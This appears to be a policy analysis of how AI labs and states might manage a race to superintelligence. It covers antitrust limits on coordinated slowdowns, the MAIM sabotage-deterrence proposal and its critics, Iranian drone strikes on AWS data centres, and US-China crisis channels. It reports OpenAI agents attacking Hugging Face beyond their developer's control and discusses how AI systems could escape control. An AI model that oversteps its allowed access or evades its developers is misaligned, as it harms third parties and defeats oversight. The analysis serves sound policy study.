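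By early October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The Justice Department's antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, suggested that current law already allows some cooperation on safety, and offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of looking for a pretext to build a cartel.

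The agreements that would let a leader pause for longer are those on how fast companies develop models or when they release them. Officials who say that no antitrust exemption is needed mostly seem to have a different kind of cooperation in mind. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares safety work with the sharing of cybersecurity information, which the two US federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to break the law. That precedent covers technical details such as vulnerabilities and defences, but it doesn't settle whether companies may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

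Lawyers disagree about whether such an agreement would be legal. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that preventing a catastrophe eventually increases output and that the law protects restrictions serving that purpose. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have weakened their case by talking about slowing down. In his view, if they had set out to write common safety protocols, delayed releases would have been a side effect.

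One risk of common protocols is that AI companies could agree not to exceed them. Carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhausts agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars for it. An agreement on AI safety should therefore leave every company free to be more careful than the rest.

The question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put it to a panel of contributors. Guidance from the Justice Department would help a little. A law that set waiting periods for everyone would avoid the problem, because companies could follow it without making agreements with one another.

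### Using the time

Extra time reduces risk only if people use it to learn or fix something. Amodei thinks the pause that some campaigners wanted in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He would spend the time on alignment, more testing, more careful company operations, and interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model.

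This is an argument for saving a lead until the models are dangerous enough to be informative. But a saved lead can disappear suddenly if a rival steals the weights or releases a better model than anyone expected. Companies also need practice at pausing. OpenAI found escape routes in September that it would not have wanted to discover with a more capable model, and Lifland likes Anthropic's 14-day experiment partly because it gives the company practice.

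How much a few months can achieve depends on how hard the safety problem is. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that a year or two of extra work would help a lot. Lifland thinks that getting the risks that low will take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping with the safety research. If the work takes five years, a seven-month lead covers about an eighth of it. A leader that spent its whole lead on safety would then still have to choose between racing and asking its rivals to slow down too.

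No company has yet paused for months and published what it learned, so nobody has evidence that settles whether to spend a lead on safety. OpenAI spent its 11 days on security flaws, which engineers can find, patch and test again. Alignment has no equally clear test of success. A leader that plans a longer pause should therefore decide beforehand which experiments it will run and what results would let it resume, and ask outside evaluators to check them. Otherwise it could use up its lead and have no better idea than before whether its models are safe.

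## Deterring a rival's bid for dominance

A follower can threaten to sabotage the leader's project if the leader goes too far, rather than trusting the leader to slow down. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a plan for keeping the peace on such threats. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in retaliation.

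Under MAIM, a state that bids for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project before it finishes. If every state expects this, none should start such a project.

### Why a rival might attack

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a bid for dominance to take the form of an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research done entirely by AI systems. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

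A rival can judge the project dangerous without predicting whether its owner will keep control of it. An owner that keeps control might develop weapons that leave its rivals at its mercy, while an AI that escapes control threatens everyone, including the owner's allies. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a recursion at full speed is likely to end in loss of control.

A rival's ability to dominate other states depends on its lead, but a project could lose control of its AI with no lead at all. At today's pace, a seven-month lead probably wouldn't let the United States dominate a nuclear power. A state that sabotages a rival to prevent a loss of control is hardly any safer if it then pursues recursive self-improvement with its own AI.

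Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the AI powers' position, because large data centres are easy to find and damage. So far there is little sign that governments agree. The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, notes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and that Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition. This is only weak evidence against MAIM, since governments don't announce covert sabotage and no project has yet started a full recursion.

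### The ladder and the measures to steady it

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder:

1. Espionage against AI developers
2. Covert sabotage, including the theft of model weights
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
4. Physical strikes on the same targets
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI

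The ladder gives the target several chances to back down and lets the attacker stop at the mildest step that works. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

To keep a clash from growing into a war, they propose that states tell one another in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a larger one. They also propose that states build large data centres far from cities and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which may not respond to threats as a cautious government would.

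Rivals also need to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary AI service, or they may attack a data centre that only runs chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and eventually to set up joint off-switches. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory.

An unusual proposal is that states agree to limit how well they protect their largest AI projects. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences, because a side that felt safe from retaliation might have been tempted to strike first. Similarly, the owner of a data centre that nobody could damage would be free to bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think that burying a data centre to protect it would take three to five times as long as normal construction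 and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They also think rivals could sabotage it before it opened.

They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. It is meant to buy time for states to develop inspections that they can trust.

### What deterrence requires

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence, tested the proposal against the general theory of deterrence. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, he lists seven conditions, which cover the red line, the threat, and how the other side weighs costs and benefits. An analyst can work with a shorter checklist:

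1. **A recognisable red line.** Both sides know which action would bring a response, and nobody can reach superintelligence without taking it.
2. **Timely detection.** The deterrer finds out early enough to act.
3. **A credible and effective threat.** The rival believes that the deterrer would attack, and that the attack would cost more than the bid is worth.
4. **Assurance.** The rival believes that if it holds back, nobody will attack it or overtake it.

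The other conditions fail without the last one, which isn't on Abecassis's list. A state has no reason to stop if it expects sabotage whatever it does, or if it expects its rival to carry on in secret.

### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks has proposed drawing a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this is about as late as anyone could react. He also worries about "salami slicing", in which a project advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

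By August 2026, Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research. If that share keeps rising, there may be no single month when Anthropic visibly crosses a threshold, and a rival would have trouble explaining why it attacked at 80 percent rather than 70.

Drawing the line at a dangerous ability is also hard, because abilities develop together. Training a model to be a better programmer will probably make it a better AI researcher too. Even developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign government has to judge its abilities from outside. Developers also often improve a model a lot after the main training is over.

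Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a red line doesn't have to be exact. Courts enforce laws that require people to be "reasonable". American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying how bad it would have to be, and nobody has tested that threat by taking down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" is too vague a trigger, but think governments can start with a rough line and clarify it through regular talks.

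A vague warning is better suited to deterring attacks on a power grid than to limiting the automation of AI research. No country disables a rival's grid as a side effect of normal business, so it can obey a vague warning without giving anything up. AI companies automate their research because it makes them more productive, and they would have to give up some of that productivity to stay clear of a vague limit. Such a limit might deter a sudden state-run crash project, but it is a poor guide for a company that automates a little more each month.

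Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the number of chips in one place. Large data centres take a long time to build, and rivals can see the construction. But such a line would hold back useful AI along with dangerous AI, and it would have to account for the huge data centres that companies already run. It would also amount to a general limit on AI development, which governments are more likely to accept in a negotiated agreement than under threat.

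### Enough warning to act

An attack has to happen before the project reaches the capability that the deterrer fears. The deterrer therefore needs

warning time ≥ time to detect + time to decide + time to act.

Suppose intelligence services need three months to discover that a rival has crossed a red line, leaders need one month to agree on an attack, and carrying it out takes another month. The attack is then complete five months after the crossing. If the rival needs twelve months from the crossing to reach the dangerous capability, the attack is complete seven months before that point. If the rival needs only three months, it reaches the capability at about the time the crossing is discovered, two months before the attack could be complete.

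Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have a recursion producing superintelligence in months to years, which they think leaves plenty of time. Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that it would go too fast for anyone to respond. On the figures above, even months may be too short, because a four-month recursion would finish before a five-month response.

Faster research shortens the warning that a red line gives. If AI progress were five times as fast as today, a danger now twelve months beyond the red line would be only 2.4 months beyond it. To get five months of warning at that pace, states would have to draw the line 25 months of today's progress before the danger.

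Detection takes three of the five months in this example. If inspectors could cut that to two weeks, the deterrer would need only two and a half months of warning, so it could just respond in time to a danger three months away. The leaders would still have to agree within a month to attack another nuclear power, on evidence that might be two weeks old.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that intelligence services could reliably detect a bid for dominance. They can count chips and data centres, but a project might pull ahead through better algorithms or more efficient use of data. DeepSeek's R1 model, developed with far less computing power than American companies were using, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. At least a dozen American labs are working on frontier models, some at several sites. Spying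 on them closely enough to judge their progress would also reveal secrets that could help the spying country catch up, so the target could easily mistake monitoring for theft.

Failing to notice a rival's bid for dominance could let it succeed, but a false alarm could start a war. Arnold imagines American analysts seeing China stockpile chips and concluding that it is about to surge ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud service.

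False alarms could easily outnumber real ones, even if intelligence services are right nine times out of ten. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival makes a bid in a given year, and that intelligence services would detect a real bid 90 percent of the time but would also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. In any given year, the chance of a correct alarm is 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5 percent, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5 percent, so about two alarms in three would be false.

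Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM. They are right that governments would spy on one another and worry about surprises anyway. But a government that has publicly promised to attack in certain circumstances is under more pressure to act on a doubtful report. The escalation ladder helps somewhat, because a government can respond to such a report by spying harder or asking for an explanation.

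Hendrycks and colleagues' main remedy is transparency, but Abecassis considers their way of achieving it circular. States are supposed to secure inspections by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, but without inspections they can't tell which projects to threaten. They could threaten something else, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but that would be blackmail, which governments have good reasons to resist.

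### How much delay an attack would cause

An attack that comes in time may still only slow the project down. In the example with a danger twelve months off, the project has seven months of work left when the attack comes in month five. If the work is limited by computing power and the owner can't replace what it loses, then disabling a fraction q of the chips causes

delay = 7 × q/(1 − q) months.

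Disabling half of a project's chips delays it by seven months. According to MIRI's Abecassis, the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium enrichment programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. An attack that disabled 11 percent of a project's chips would delay it by less than a month.

The attacker can try again, but each attack takes time to prepare. The table assumes an attack every five months against a project that would otherwise take twelve months.

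| Delay from each attack | Attacks before the project finishes | Total time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 14 months |
| 2 months | 3 | 18 months |
| 3 months | 4 | 24 months |
| 5 months or more | No limit | Never, while the attacks continue |

Attacks can stop the project for good only if each one delays it by at least as long as the attacker needs to prepare the next. The attacker may be quicker the second time because it knows where to look, but the target will have moved equipment and improved its defences.

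Abecassis has taken part in war games in which the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed, but he hasn't seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. As he says, this is a small sample, and a game's results depend on what its designers and players believe about sabotage.

A follower may only want to delay the leader. If it is seven months behind, a seven-month delay would let it catch up, provided its own project continued. That would remove its fear of being dominated, at least for a while, but the two projects would then be racing side by side after an attack, and any peace between them would be fragile.

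### Whether the threat would deter anyone

A threat of sabotage deters a bid only if the bid looks worse than holding back. Let G be what a state would gain from a successful bid, K what it would lose if sabotaged, and s the chance that sabotage succeeds, with holding back worth zero. The threat works when

s > G/(G + K).

If the gain is ten times the loss, sabotage has to succeed at least 91 percent of the time, rising to 99 percent if the gain is 100 times the loss. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the prize is lasting dominance over the world, so by their own account the gain is enormous.

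K may also be small. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, whose critique Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it may decide that it might as well try. Abecassis concludes that a deterrer would have to add punishments, such as attacks on targets outside AI. These would raise K but also make a wider war more likely. He accepts that a cautious government might still hold back if it thought it would very likely lose a huge investment.

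Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is worth making even if the rival presses on, because the rival then has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and may choose a less dangerous way to develop AI. If it hardens its data centres and refuses to talk, other states learn what it intends. This defence is reasonable but more modest than the original claim, since a policy that slows rivals down and reveals their intentions could still fail to prevent the race.

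The mildest attacks also make poor warnings. Training a large model often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, so the target of covert sabotage may think it has a bug. The attack can then delay the project without the target learning that a rival wants it to stop. A company could also make the reverse mistake and blame a foreign power for its own engineers' error.

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a country threatened with sabotage could deter it. In 2018 the American government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders considering a cyberattack on an American AI project would have to take that into account, and a missile strike on American soil would be even more dangerous. They might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

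Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American policy as evidence that vague threats work. If they are right, the policy should also discourage attacks on American data centres, so the example counts against MAIM at least as much as for it.

Mazarr objects on more practical grounds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He also doesn't expect intelligence to be good enough to justify starting a war. In their RAND critique, he and his colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia. He also points out that a state that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked could prevent the attack, so the threat gives the state a reason to hurry.

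If most of a project's chips were at a few sites, an attacker could slow it without hitting hundreds of targets. Mazarr's point applies more strongly to a whole country's AI industry, in which several companies are only weeks apart. If an attacker sabotaged one American company, another would take the lead.

Most people today see building AI as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that officials, as they come to understand superintelligence, will see a bid for it as an act of war and sabotage as self-defence. The idea of keeping peace through mutual destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930 too. Attitudes may change this way, but until they do, a state that attacks first should expect others to treat it as the aggressor.

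### Compared with nuclear deterrence

The comparison below draws mainly on seven features that Wildeford and Delaney think made nuclear deterrence work.

| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A state responds after an attack | A state attacks before the rival's project finishes |
| Red line | The launch of nuclear weapons | Fully automated AI research, which companies approach gradually |
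| Visibility | Satellites and radar can detect missiles in flight | Outsiders can see data centres but not what runs inside them |
| Attribution | The victim usually knows who attacked | The victim may not know who sabotaged its project |
| Ability to respond | Submarines and other hidden forces survive a first strike | A finished superintelligence might be able to block the attack |
| Effect | Near-certain devastation | A delay of uncertain length |
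| Control | Warheads don't launch themselves | An advanced AI system might escape its owner |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know how it works | Many governments may never have considered it |

Hendrycks and Khoja call much of the comparison between MAD and MAIM unhelpful, because MAD depends on retaliation and MAIM on preemption. Attribution matters less under MAIM, since a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. The attacker also doesn't need to survive a first strike, because it strikes first. They add that MAD has kept the peace even though its assumptions have never fully held.

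This answers the objections about attribution and retaliation, but not those about red lines, visibility and effect, which matter at least as much for preemption. It also means MAD's record isn't evidence for MAIM. Mazarr says MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. A government that receives an alarming report can wait under MAD, since it can still retaliate if the report proves true, but under MAIM it may lose its only chance to act.

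Hendrycks and Khoja's own example of preemption, published in September 2025, is the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. Less than six months later, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. Whatever caused that war, the example doesn't suggest that preemption reliably stays limited.

### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Data centres became military targets during that war. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had confirmed direct hits by Iranian drones on two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damage to a third in Bahrain from a drone that landed nearby. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water used to fight the fires damaged equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes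 hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* dates the strikes to 1 March and cites the Uptime Institute, which described them as the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider.

Each AWS region consists of at least three separate zones so that one can take over if another fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the outages affected banking and payments. Later in March, Amazon confirmed to Reuters that there had been another disruption in Bahrain after more drone activity.

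The damage lasted far longer than first reports suggested. By September, AWS had told customers it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). AWS said the damage in Bahrain was more than its backup arrangements were designed to withstand.

In July, Iran also claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, could not verify this independently, so analysts shouldn't count it as a confirmed attack.

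The confirmed strikes support Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that data centres are vulnerable. AP notes that the sites are too big to hide and that their guards, fences and cameras, meant to keep out intruders, can't stop missiles. Drones put some data centres out of service for more than six months, longer than the five-month cycle in the example above.

But the attacks damaged the buildings much more than Amazon's business. AP described the early disruption as local and limited, and Amazon urged its customers to move their work to other regions. A frontier project with chips in several places could also move its work, although moving a large training run is harder than moving a bank's website.

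Work on over $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf states has generally continued despite the attacks, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), although insurance has become much more expensive. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened anyone in the region who provides money, land or energy to AI companies that help Iran's enemies. The Emirates may respond to the attacks by spreading a planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country, according to a Reuters report cited by EnterpriseAM. This would make later attacks harder.

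Iran's strikes are good evidence about how buildings and companies cope with attack, but they are poor evidence about how far two nuclear powers would escalate if China attacked an American training project in peacetime. Iran was already at war when it struck, it hit commercial cloud sites in third countries, and it wasn't trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

### Vulnerable or resilient data centres

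Spreading out data centres, as the Emirates may do, is close to what MAIM's critics at RAND recommend. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict, drawing on measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. Under Mazarr's similar plan, Resilient Equilibrium, Washington and Beijing would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, avoid falling far behind, and disperse, harden and defend its data centres.

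Mazarr wants data centres to be resilient so that nobody thinks an attack would work. This directly contradicts Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay vulnerable so that nobody dares to make a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a heavily hardened, secretive race would cause panic.

The underlying disagreement is about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects AI to advance in thousands of small steps, much faster in some fields than in others, and expects discoveries to take years to turn into weapons or products. In that case, no single moment would give one side complete dominance, and a resilient data centre would threaten nobody. But if recursive self-improvement could produce an overwhelming advantage within months, rivals would see the same data centre as preparation for a bid for dominance.

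Mazarr's view better fits the evidence so far, since AI research did not seem to be accelerating itself in mid-2026. But a promise not to attack is easiest to keep while neither side feels threatened, so his plan would be hardest to sustain if AI advanced faster than he expects. He also accepts that leaders might act rashly just because they believed a decisive moment was near.

As a compromise, states could protect ordinary AI services and keep spare capacity for them, while leaving the few largest training sites open to inspection and, as a last resort, to attack. But the same chips can both train and run models, so each side would have to be sure that the protected sites weren't training anything large.

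### How the length of the lead changes the danger

A follower's reason to attack depends on how far behind it expects to be in capability. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, apparently one of the proposal's original authors, accepts that neither side has much reason to sabotage the other if both are confident that the gap will stay small, but adds that a short lead in time could still become a large gap in capability if research sped up.

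The trade-off can be put in a simple form. Let d be the chance that the leader's project would let it dominate the follower, c the chance that the leader would lose control of it, and s the chance that an attack would stop it. If dominance, loss of control and a major war are all equally bad for the follower, it gains by attacking as long as the chance that the attack starts such a war is below

s × (d + c).

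These figures are invented:

| Follower | d | c | s | Highest risk of war worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close behind | 5% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Far behind, still able to sabotage the leader | 40% | 5% | 50% | 22.5% |
| Far behind, with little ability left | 40% | 5% | 20% | 9% |

The most dangerous follower in this example is one that has fallen far behind but can still do serious damage. A close follower has less to fear from the leader's success and is roughly as worried as everyone else about a loss of control.

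A distant follower would probably lose its options gradually. Its hackers would fall behind first, as the leader used better AI to protect its networks. Its missiles would work for much longer, because the leader would need years to build a defence against them. The follower could therefore lose the mild steps on the ladder while keeping the ones most likely to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

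Trying to extend the lead can make sabotage more likely. Better security for model weights makes the leader's advantage last longer and keeps dangerous models away from criminals, but it also prevents the follower from catching up by stealing the weights instead of resorting to sabotage. Chip controls that lengthened the American lead to 12 or 24 months would give China more reason to consider sabotage. The United States could reduce that danger by also offering assurances, such as access to some of the benefits of its AI or a promise not to use it to weaken China's nuclear forces. China would want a way to verify that promise.

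With American AI projects seven months ahead and progress at today's pace, China has good means of attacking them but only a weak motive. If AI made research five times faster, the same seven-month lead would soon equal 35 months of today's progress, giving China a much stronger motive. China would also have only a fifth as much time to decide whether a report of an American bid for dominance was true.

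## Preventing incidents from becoming crises

A government that fears sabotage of its AI projects will suspect a rival whenever someone breaks into its computers. AI agents make intent harder to judge because they can attack a foreign system without being told to. The victim sees the same intrusion whether a government ordered it or a company lost control of a test. A state could also order an attack and then blame a runaway agent.

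The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how long it can take to find out what happened. OpenAI's agents carried it out from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese cloud provider, officials in Beijing would have had a week to wonder why American servers had attacked it. Washington might have sincerely denied American involvement and then had to retract the denial, which would have given Beijing less reason to believe the next one.

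An AI model's country of origin is a poor clue to who used it in an attack. In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called for defences against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But many Chinese companies publish their model weights, so a criminal anywhere could be running one of these models.

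### What a working channel needs

A crisis channel lets one government warn another about an incident, or ask about one, before either decides how to respond. To work under pressure, it needs five things:

1. **Named contacts.** Each side has someone on duty at all hours who can reach the country's leaders and the AI companies.
2. **Agreed triggers.** Both sides know which incidents they must report, such as an agent entering a system in the other country or escaping its developer's control.
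3. **A time limit.** A first notice is due within hours, even if most of the facts are missing.
4. **Minimum content.** The notice gives the time of the incident, the systems affected, whether the agents are still running and how the victim can block them.
5. **Regular tests.** Each side sends practice messages and checks that the other answers.

The time limit is hard to set. If it runs from when a developer identifies the agents as its own, OpenAI could have waited until 20 July to report the Hugging Face attack and still met the deadline. The victim therefore also needs the right to ask about an attack and get a quick answer, even if the other government can only say that it is checking.

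Governments also depend on companies to tell them about incidents. A California law passed in 2025 gave frontier developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state. If a developer took a week to identify its agents and then used all 15 days, officials would hear about the attack 22 days after it ended. A government that promises to notify a rival within hours has to require its own developers to report much faster.

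An attacker can also apologise and call its intrusion an accident. Suppose the victim thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If an honest operator and an attacker would both apologise, an apology doesn't change those odds. A full list of the systems entered is better evidence, because an attacker would lose its access by providing one. If 90 percent of honest operators and only 10 percent of attackers would provide the list, receiving it raises the probability of an accident from 50 to 90 percent. The victim can check part of the list against its own records.

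Both sides will be tempted to leave information out of their notices. A notice that explains which software flaw an agent used lets the rival exploit that flaw until everyone has repaired it. The notice also reveals something about how capable the developer's unreleased model is. The agreed minimum should therefore cover what the victim needs to stop the intrusion, without requiring details of the model.

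### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American staff needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened that August. It carried text rather than speech, which gave each side time to translate and think. Operators sent test messages every hour.

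The line proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American carrier planes in the area were only going to help the ship. The Soviet navy was nearby and could easily have misread the flights. An AI incident notice would likewise explain an alarming event before the other side guesses at its cause.

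Leaders can still lie over a hotline. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, President Jimmy Carter protested over the US-Soviet hotline, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops. Carter publicly called the answer false.

In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use existing nuclear-risk communication centres to ask each other about cyber incidents. The Obama administration used this channel in 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. Russia denied that it was interfering, and there was no way to settle the dispute through the channel.

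The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with more routine dangers. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing one another at close range and sometimes collided. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, use standard signals and not point weapons at each other's ships. They also promised three to five days' notice of planned activities that would endanger shipping, and met every year to review incidents. The meetings continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1985 John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s.

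This agreement is probably the better model for AI. Escaped agents are likely to cause many small incidents before they cause a serious one, and technical staff could deal with most of the small ones without involving presidents. Yearly reviews would also let the two sides revise their triggers as agents change. But a government may not know whose agent is on its network, whereas a naval officer can usually see which country's ship has come too close. The agent may also belong to a company that the other government doesn't control, whereas a naval officer can give orders to his own ship.

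The 1972 agreement also couldn't stop deliberate acts. In 1988 Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships that had entered waters the Soviet Union claimed in the Black Sea.

### Calls that China did not answer

The United States and China have had military communication lines for years, but Beijing has often declined to use them in a crisis. After a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in April 2001, Chinese officials didn't return the American ambassador's calls for hours, and China held the American crew for 11 days. In 2008, the two defence ministries agreed to set up a direct telephone link. Kurt Campbell, then a White House official, said in 2021 that American calls on such lines had rung for hours in empty rooms.

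China cancelled several sets of military talks with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart about the Chinese balloon that the United States had just shot down. Senior military contacts resumed only at the end of that year.

Chinese officials have long worried that safety arrangements would encourage American forces to operate closer to China's coast. Leaving a call unanswered is also a way to protest, and an officer who does answer may not be authorized to speak until the leadership has settled on a position. So a new channel needs to explicitly require both sides to answer, and both should agree not to suspend it during other disputes. China has a better reason to comply on AI than it did on naval patrols, because its own companies'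 AI agents could escape too.

### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to start talks between their governments on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, the two leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this point in their published accounts of the meeting. The pledge covered no other decisions, and neither side offered a way to check compliance.

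The current talks began as part of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry says Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the two sides' trade talks, agreed to set up an AI dialogue and held its first session during consultations from 20 to 23 September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Trump and Xi announced the results after their summit in Washington two days later.

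According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the purpose of the U.S.-China dialogue was "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (super intelligence), with another exchange by November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same purpose but calls the technology AI. Both governments also announced a communication channel for incidents.

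The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the name "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. This difference matters more here than it would in most agreements, because the two sides should at least agree on whether a fault in an ordinary chatbot counts as an incident.

The two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's list of summit outcomes in *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) on 中国军网, the Chinese military's news site. The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel, since a commander who sees a military network fail is likely to call another commander, not a finance official. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued these working groups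 for their potential to stop disputes from escalating, although the summit produced no major breakthrough.

Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent has suggested possible subjects for the dialogue, including how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from non-state groups. In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Better testing could prevent some of the incidents that a channel can only help with after they have begun.

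### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's summary, in which Xi asked Trump to help "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry also said that Trump called for cooperation, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the ministry's account.

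The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply.

Bessent gave the only detailed account of a military pledge. He told CNBC that both leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, he said both sides had agreed not to launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. The second version is much narrower, because it could allow an AI system to shoot down a drone or shut off a hostile server by itself, which the first would prohibit.

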